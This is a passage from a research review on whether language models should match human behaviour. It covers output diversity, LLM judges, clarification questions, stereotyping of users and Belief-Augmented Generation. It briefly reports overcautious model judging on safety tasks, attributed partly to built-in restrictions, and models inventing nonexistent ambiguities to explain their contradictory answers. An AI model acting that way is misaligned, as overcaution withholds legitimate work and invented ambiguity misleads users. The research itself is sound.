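These experiments mostly record choices, such as pressing a key to indicate whether "bloodshed" is an English word, so they reveal little about free text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions after successive stages of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, instruction tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The researchers then trained a base model on about a thousand examples, one of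 which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model did not use the sandwich comparison, and 48% of its answers called time a river. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of it, whereas one example was enough to reinforce a metaphor it already favoured. Fortier, Chen and West conclude that models learn these preferences before post-training, which then reveals and amplifies them.

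Fortier and colleagues measured only how similar a model's answers are to each other. Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can tell how much similarity is too much. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) does include human text. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of published short stories and compared each model's next sentence with the author's. The author's sentence was two to four times as surprising as the model's, measured by the models' own probabilities, and the gap was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models. But with only one human sentence per context, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from variety among writers and how much from a model's poor predictions of what any writer would do.

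*The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) contradicts the idea that post-training is to blame. It extended the 2023 work to 500 story prompts with ten human stories each, and found no significant difference between two base models and two instruction-tuned ones, but a large effect of decoding. The study measured how much the stories for each prompt differed from each other, then compared the regions that the model and human scores covered across all prompts. The best overlap between a model's region and the human one was 0.43 out of 1. This measure ignores how model stories differ from human ones, so the model that talks about Paris could still score well. Unlike the 2023 work, it also doesn't compare the model with people on the same prompt. The study tested only four models, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies.

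Models also differ from people in ways other than variety. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* measured how far generated texts were from human ones on its 67 linguistic features, such as past tense and word length, using 600 texts for each register. In every register, all seven models were further from people than two samples of human texts were from each other. The difference was particularly large in spoken conversation. All the models used longer words than people do. Including a few examples in the prompt usually helped only slightly, and bigger models weren't reliably closer to people. Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters came closest in conversation, fiction and news, while the 70-billion-parameter Apertus came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. The study can't show whether post-training caused the differences, because it tested no base models.

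### Scoring stories by human levels

Comparing whole distributions takes many responses per input. Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024), in *Not (yet) the whole story*, used people as a standard in a simpler way. In visual storytelling, a model writes a short story for a sequence of pictures. Existing measures scored three properties of such stories:

- grounding, or how well the things the story mentions match the pictures
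- coherence, or how probable each sentence is as a continuation of those before it
- lack of repetition

Nobody knew what a good score was, since a story that mentions only what is visible may well be dull. The authors therefore aimed for the level in a human story about the same pictures. If G, C and R are the three scores, with H for the human story and M for the model's, the distance is

d = (|C_H − C_M| + |G_H − G_M| + |R_H − R_M|) / 3

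On a test set of about 5,000 picture sequences, the general-purpose model LLaVA came closest, with a distance of 0.16. TAPM, a specialised model one fiftieth its size, scored 0.21. Replacing TAPM's language component with the newer Llama 2 brought it level with LLaVA.

Five people then compared 100 stories from each of these two models with the human ones. They preferred the human story in 46% of cases for one model and 57% for the other. They preferred LLaVA's story in 16.6% of cases and the upgraded TAPM's in 6.2%, and otherwise judged the two stories equally good or bad. The distance was larger on average where people preferred the human story, although this difference was statistically significant only for TAPM. But annotators also cared about things the distance doesn't measure, such as emotion and an overall plot. All five preferred a story about a couple's first meal after their wedding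 to a flat list of events at a dinner party, even though the wedding story scored lower on all three measures.

The distance also captures less of human behaviour than the 2023 method because it compares one generated story with one human story, so it can't detect a model that tells every story the same way. Two people's stories about the same pictures would also differ in their scores, and it is hard to say whether 0.16 is close without knowing by how much.

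Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle tested newer models on sequences of film stills in a 2025 follow-up, *On the Challenges in Evaluating Visually Grounded Stories*. Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest distance, 0.163, but they still found stories whose topic, characters or emotions were inconsistent. In one human story, a woman cries because she has finally found a job, and the friends go out to celebrate. In Qwen's version, she is in shock over a betrayal, and the friends find someone else's money and decide to go to a chili-dog restaurant. *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative* (2025) measured a property that the three scores miss. People switch between references to different characters and things in highly varied ways while keeping the story consistent, and models are worse at keeping track of such mixed references.

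### Can a model stand in for human judges?

If automatic scores miss what readers care about, researchers can ask readers, but this is slow and expensive. Many now ask a language model to judge instead. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and 18 colleagues (2024), including Fernández, Plank and Giulianelli, tested whether this works. They collected 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged, and asked 11 models to judge them, using the original instructions where these were available.

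For judgements in categories, they used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For ratings on a scale, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if model and people rank all items in the same order. Where several people had judged each item, the authors also estimated how well a single person agrees with the group's pooled judgement. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50, but its results varied enormously:

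| What the judge assesses | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text follows instructions | kappa | 0.84 | not available |
| The same, with items designed to mislead | kappa | 0.58 | not available |
| Factual consistency of summaries | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of replies in Topical Chat | correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
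| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The difficulty of the task explains only part of this. People agreed moderately well with one another about the chat replies, but GPT-4o did not agree with them. On safety, it agreed with people less often than chance would predict, which the authors attribute partly to the models' built-in restrictions on sensitive topics. Models agreed more with non-experts than with experts on rating tasks, and more with people's judgements of human-written text than of generated text. The second result is a problem because researchers most want models to judge generated text. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably improve agreement.

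Bavaresco and colleagues advise researchers to check a model against human judgements for the specific task before using it as a judge. They tested models from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the advice doesn't depend on the scores. They add that agreement may not be enough, since a model and its human annotators can share a bias. Each model in their test also gives only one verdict per item, so it could pass without showing how much people disagree.

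## When should a model not copy people?

Someone who hears "Where's the bus headed?" at a busy junction can ask which bus the speaker means. Pragmatics, the study of how people use context to make themselves understood, treats such clarification questions as one of the main ways to keep a conversation on track. A model can also ask which response the user needs, instead of giving several responses the probabilities that people would give them. Experiments by Fernández and others suggest that people's behaviour is an unreliable guide for training models when to ask.

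### People ask inconsistently

*Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (Testoni and Fernández, 2024) uses CoDraw, a game in which a "Teller" describes a clip-art scene and a "Drawer" rebuilds it without seeing it. The Drawer chooses from 58 pictures, such as a tree or a girl, and sets their size, position and direction. Human players produced about 10,000 dialogues, and the Drawer asked for clarification at least once in about 40% of them.

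The researchers tested whether people ask questions at the moments when a model is uncertain. They measured the uncertainty of a small neural network that plays the Drawer at every turn. For the size of a picture, they used the entropy of the probabilities the network gave to small, medium and large. A statistical model used these uncertainties to predict whether the human Drawer had asked a question at each turn. Its average precision, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.188, against 0.142 for random guessing. The link between the network's uncertainty and people's questions did not get stronger as the network learned to play better.

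The human players did not follow a consistent strategy. Tellers gave 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned a picture but not its size. Drawers replied to 23% of these with a question, and only 27% of those questions were about size, so Drawers asked about a missing size about one time in sixteen. When the location was missing, about a quarter of Drawers asked about it. Some players may take more risks than others, or expect the details to come later.

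Testoni and Fernández then let the network ask about size. Whenever it asked, a program inserted a question such as "what size is the tree?" and took the answer from the original scene. They compared several ways of deciding when to ask:

| When the network asks about size | Sizes correct |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| Where the human player asked about size | 77.3% |
| Where a model trained on human questions would ask | 80.1% |
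| Only when its own uncertainty is very high | 82.4% |
| Also when its own uncertainty is moderate | 87.3% |

Following the human timing worked badly partly because people rarely asked about size. But even in dialogues with at least one question, questions raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the network's own moderate uncertainty triggered them, and by 6 when they followed the human timing. With equal numbers of questions, the model trained on human questions did little better than one that asked at random turns.

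Testoni and Fernández conclude that human questions may not be the best training signal for deciding when to ask. This is plausible because people's questions resolve their own doubts, which differ from the network's uncertainties. However, the evidence is narrow because the questions used a fixed wording and concerned one attribute, the answers were always correct, and the network was far simpler than a large language model.

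In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found a similar mismatch with larger models. They studied 100 dialogues in which an "Architect" tells a "Builder" how to stack coloured blocks in Minecraft. Experts had marked the expressions that could refer to more than one thing. Such an expression was close to the subject of a later clarification question in only one case. Much of the ambiguity was harmless. For example, when the Architect says "that is great", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" refers to. Builders did ask about the task, such as which colour to use, and often built something first and then asked "like that?"

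The dialogues contained 16 ambiguous references to objects. Human Builders queried none of them at the time, while Llama 3.3 70B queried five. In another case, an Architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The human Builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work, whereas a model asked which of two places the Architect meant. But the models asked partly because the researchers had told them they must ask a question if an instruction was potentially unclear. The researchers also didn't measure whether the questions led to better buildings.

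Guessing is often sensible in Minecraft because the Architect sees a mistake immediately and can correct it. But a chatbot's user may have no way of noticing that the model answered a different question from the one they meant.

### Ambiguity and stereotypes

People with visual impairments may ask a model about a photograph without knowing that it shows several buses. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, tested what models do in such cases. They wrote 500 questions about real photographs, each of which mentions one thing, such as "the bus", when the photograph shows several. They avoided photographs in which one candidate stood out. There is no gold answer, so they sorted responses by how they dealt with the ambiguity:

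- **Explicit** responses ask which bus the user means or describe more than one.
- **Implicit** responses describe one bus but identify it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue", which gives the user a chance to notice a misunderstanding.
- **High-risk** responses describe one bus as if it were the only one, as in "The bus is red".

Four people each answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their responses were explicit. About half of these asked for clarification, and the rest described several candidates. The best model, GPT-4o, responded explicitly to 43.3% of the questions, always by describing several candidates. LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk responses more than 79% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

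When the models described only one candidate, they chose the largest or most central one about 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for random choice. A user who doesn't know about the other candidates can't tell that the model chose one for its position in the frame.

People were a useful standard in this test, although they had let most ambiguities pass in Minecraft. A likely reason for the difference is that participants in this test had no shared task or earlier conversation to help them guess, and no chance to see whether a guess was wrong.

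The second part of the study used 240 questions about computer-generated images, each showing two people who differ in gender, ethnicity or disability status. Each question contains an adjective stereotypically associated with one of them. For example, when Testoni and colleagues asked what "the assertive person" was wearing, GPT-4o chose the person who fitted the stereotype and answered that it was a red T-shirt. All three models tested usually did the same. Only Molmo came close to a balance, and only for gender.

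When the researchers removed the adjective and asked what "the person" was wearing in the same images, GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit responses in all but one case. The models could therefore detect that there were two people, but a stereotype was enough to make them choose one.

The researchers did not ask people these questions because they thought models should avoid stereotypes "irrespective of how a group of human annotators might respond". This departs from the distributional standard. Suppose an image shows a man and a woman, and 80 out of 100 people assume that the assertive person is the man. A model that described the man 80% of the time would match them perfectly, with a DistCE of zero, but it would also pass the stereotype on to its users.

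Models can also apply stereotypes to the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The simulated users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others were stereotypically associated with an age, gender, race or economic class. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict which group the model associated with the user.

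When users had not said who they were, the probe indicated that Gemma treated them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. When asked "What is my race?" or similar questions, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But the assumption could show up in their responses to other requests. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama was asked for a story about "a cultural festival from my culture" and wrote one featuring Korean street food and K-pop.

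Stating one's identity helped but was not always enough. For example, if a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about clothing design, a model could come to represent him as a woman. Even Llama, which retained introductions best, represented the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations whose topics conflicted with the user's stated gender.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by adjusting the model's internal values towards the stated group. The technique failed for users who had not stated a group. Steering the model towards having no information about the user made its answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often.

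Fernández and her co-authors accept that adapting to a user can be helpful, but they argue that it should not rest on stereotypes alone. They want models to tell users when they infer an identity, and they want users to control how it affects the responses. People also infer identities from each other's hobbies, and a model trained on human text may well have learned the habit from them. The authors still treat it as a harm to reduce. Anyone who uses human behaviour as a standard must therefore first decide which human patterns a model should reproduce.

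### Deciding from the model's own samples

If human behaviour is an unreliable guide to when a model should ask, the model's own uncertainty is an alternative. In May 2026, Baan and colleagues proposed a way to use it with large language models, which they call Belief-Augmented Generation. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's question ten times. These samples are its belief state.
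2. A new prompt gives the model the question together with its ten answers.
3. The model chooses a strategy. It should answer if the samples agree, ask for clarification if they reflect different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other for no such reason.
4. If the model asked and the user replied, it draws ten new samples and decides whether to answer or abstain.

For example, when a user asked who plays the queen on *Game of Thrones*, a model's sampled answers included Emilia Clarke and Lena Headey. The model asked which queen the user meant, and the user named Margaery Tyrell. Nine of the ten new samples then contained the right answer, Natalie Dormer, so the model gave that answer.

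Baan and colleagues tested six models on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real Google searches that annotators had checked for multiple readings. For each ambiguous question, they picked one reading at random as the user's intent. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, simulated the user and graded the answers against the reference answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the first of three prompt versions.

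| Model | Ordinary answer | Told the intended reading | Offered the three strategies | Offered strategies and samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 54.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 63.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.8 |

The samples helped the Qwen models most. Gemini gained 9.7 points, but 8.3 of them came from offering it the three strategies without any samples.

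The scores leave out questions on which a model abstained, so these gains don't mean that the models answered more questions correctly. If a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and then abstains on 37 that it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises to 63% with the same 40 correct answers. Abstaining was the main source of improvement for the Qwen models, while Gemini benefited more evenly from all three strategies.

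Without the method, models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. With it, they did so far more often, and mostly on the right questions. On average over the three prompts, Qwen3-14B's ordinary accuracy was 68.5% on the questions it chose to answer at once, 16.5% on those it chose to clarify and 12.2% on those it abstained from. These figures imply that it answered only about half of the questions at once. The same calculation gives about four fifths for Gemini.

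The models were much worse at telling whether a question was ambiguous or they just didn't know the answer. Depending on the model, annotators had judged 55% to 64% of the questions it asked the user to clarify to be ambiguous, hardly more than the 52% to 55% among those it answered immediately. Gemini did better without the samples, at 77%. Sometimes a model invented an ambiguity to explain its own contradictory answers. For example, when its samples named different actors for a film role, it could ask the user to choose between adaptations that do not exist.

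Clarification also can't help a model that doesn't know the answer. Qwen3-8B improved by less than one point when the researchers told it which reading the user intended.

The method evaluates a response by whether it serves the user's intent, and a decision to ask or abstain by whether it reflects the model's own uncertainty. Neither criterion depends on what people would do. Baan and colleagues suspect that people would also struggle to recognise many of these questions as ambiguous, since this can take specialised knowledge, such as knowing that "Gimme Shelter" has two singers. They suggest that models may need to meet a higher standard because people now use them in place of search engines.

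### What users and overseers can see

A single fluent answer doesn't show the uncertainty that ten samples can reveal. This matters to users deciding whether to rely on an answer, and to anyone who checks a model's output before others act on it. Short answers can make the problem worse. With no instruction about length, OLMo2-13B gave the release date of a Harry Potter film "in the United States". When asked for one sentence, it gave the same date without the country, so a reader elsewhere would not know that the date might be different where they live.

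A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. If the model has learned a false claim firmly enough, it will repeat that claim ten times, and its output under Belief-Augmented Generation will state the claim confidently. An overseer therefore still needs outside evidence for claims that matter.

A model's written reasoning can also mention ambiguity that its final answer leaves out. When Testoni and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step about their photographs, 69% of its responses mentioned several candidates somewhere. For one photograph, it listed three aeroplanes with blue, red and red tails, then answered "red" because the plane in the centre was the most prominent. For every model they tested, fewer than one in six final answers acknowledged the ambiguity, so a user who read only the answer would usually have missed it.

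Users must be able to read a model's reasoning to benefit from it. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that making models reason in the user's language makes their reasoning easier to oversee but their answers less accurate. Some users may therefore have to choose between reasoning they can check and an answer that is more likely to be right.

### Other views of human-likeness

Ulmer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models should express uncertainty more as people do. They are concerned with how a model communicates, which is closer to sounding like a person than to matching a distribution of responses. A model could follow their proposal and still use its own uncertainty to decide when to express doubt. If its samples contradicted each other, a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" would mislead users, however natural it sounded.

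Other researchers doubt that human-likeness is a good goal. In a 2025 paper, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng criticised the habit of basing language-model research on assumptions about people. Their objection covers more than tone and also applies to the distributional sense of human-likeness wherever researchers use people as the standard without giving a reason. Fernández and her co-authors give a reason for tasks on which people can legitimately differ, but they don't extend it to stereotypes. Baan and colleagues' method for deciding when to ask doesn't depend on that reason.

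The HumT study, also from 2025, measured how human-like the tone of a text is and found that users in many contexts preferred responses that sounded less human. It concerns human-likeness only in the sense of sounding like a person, so it isn't evidence against matching the human distribution.
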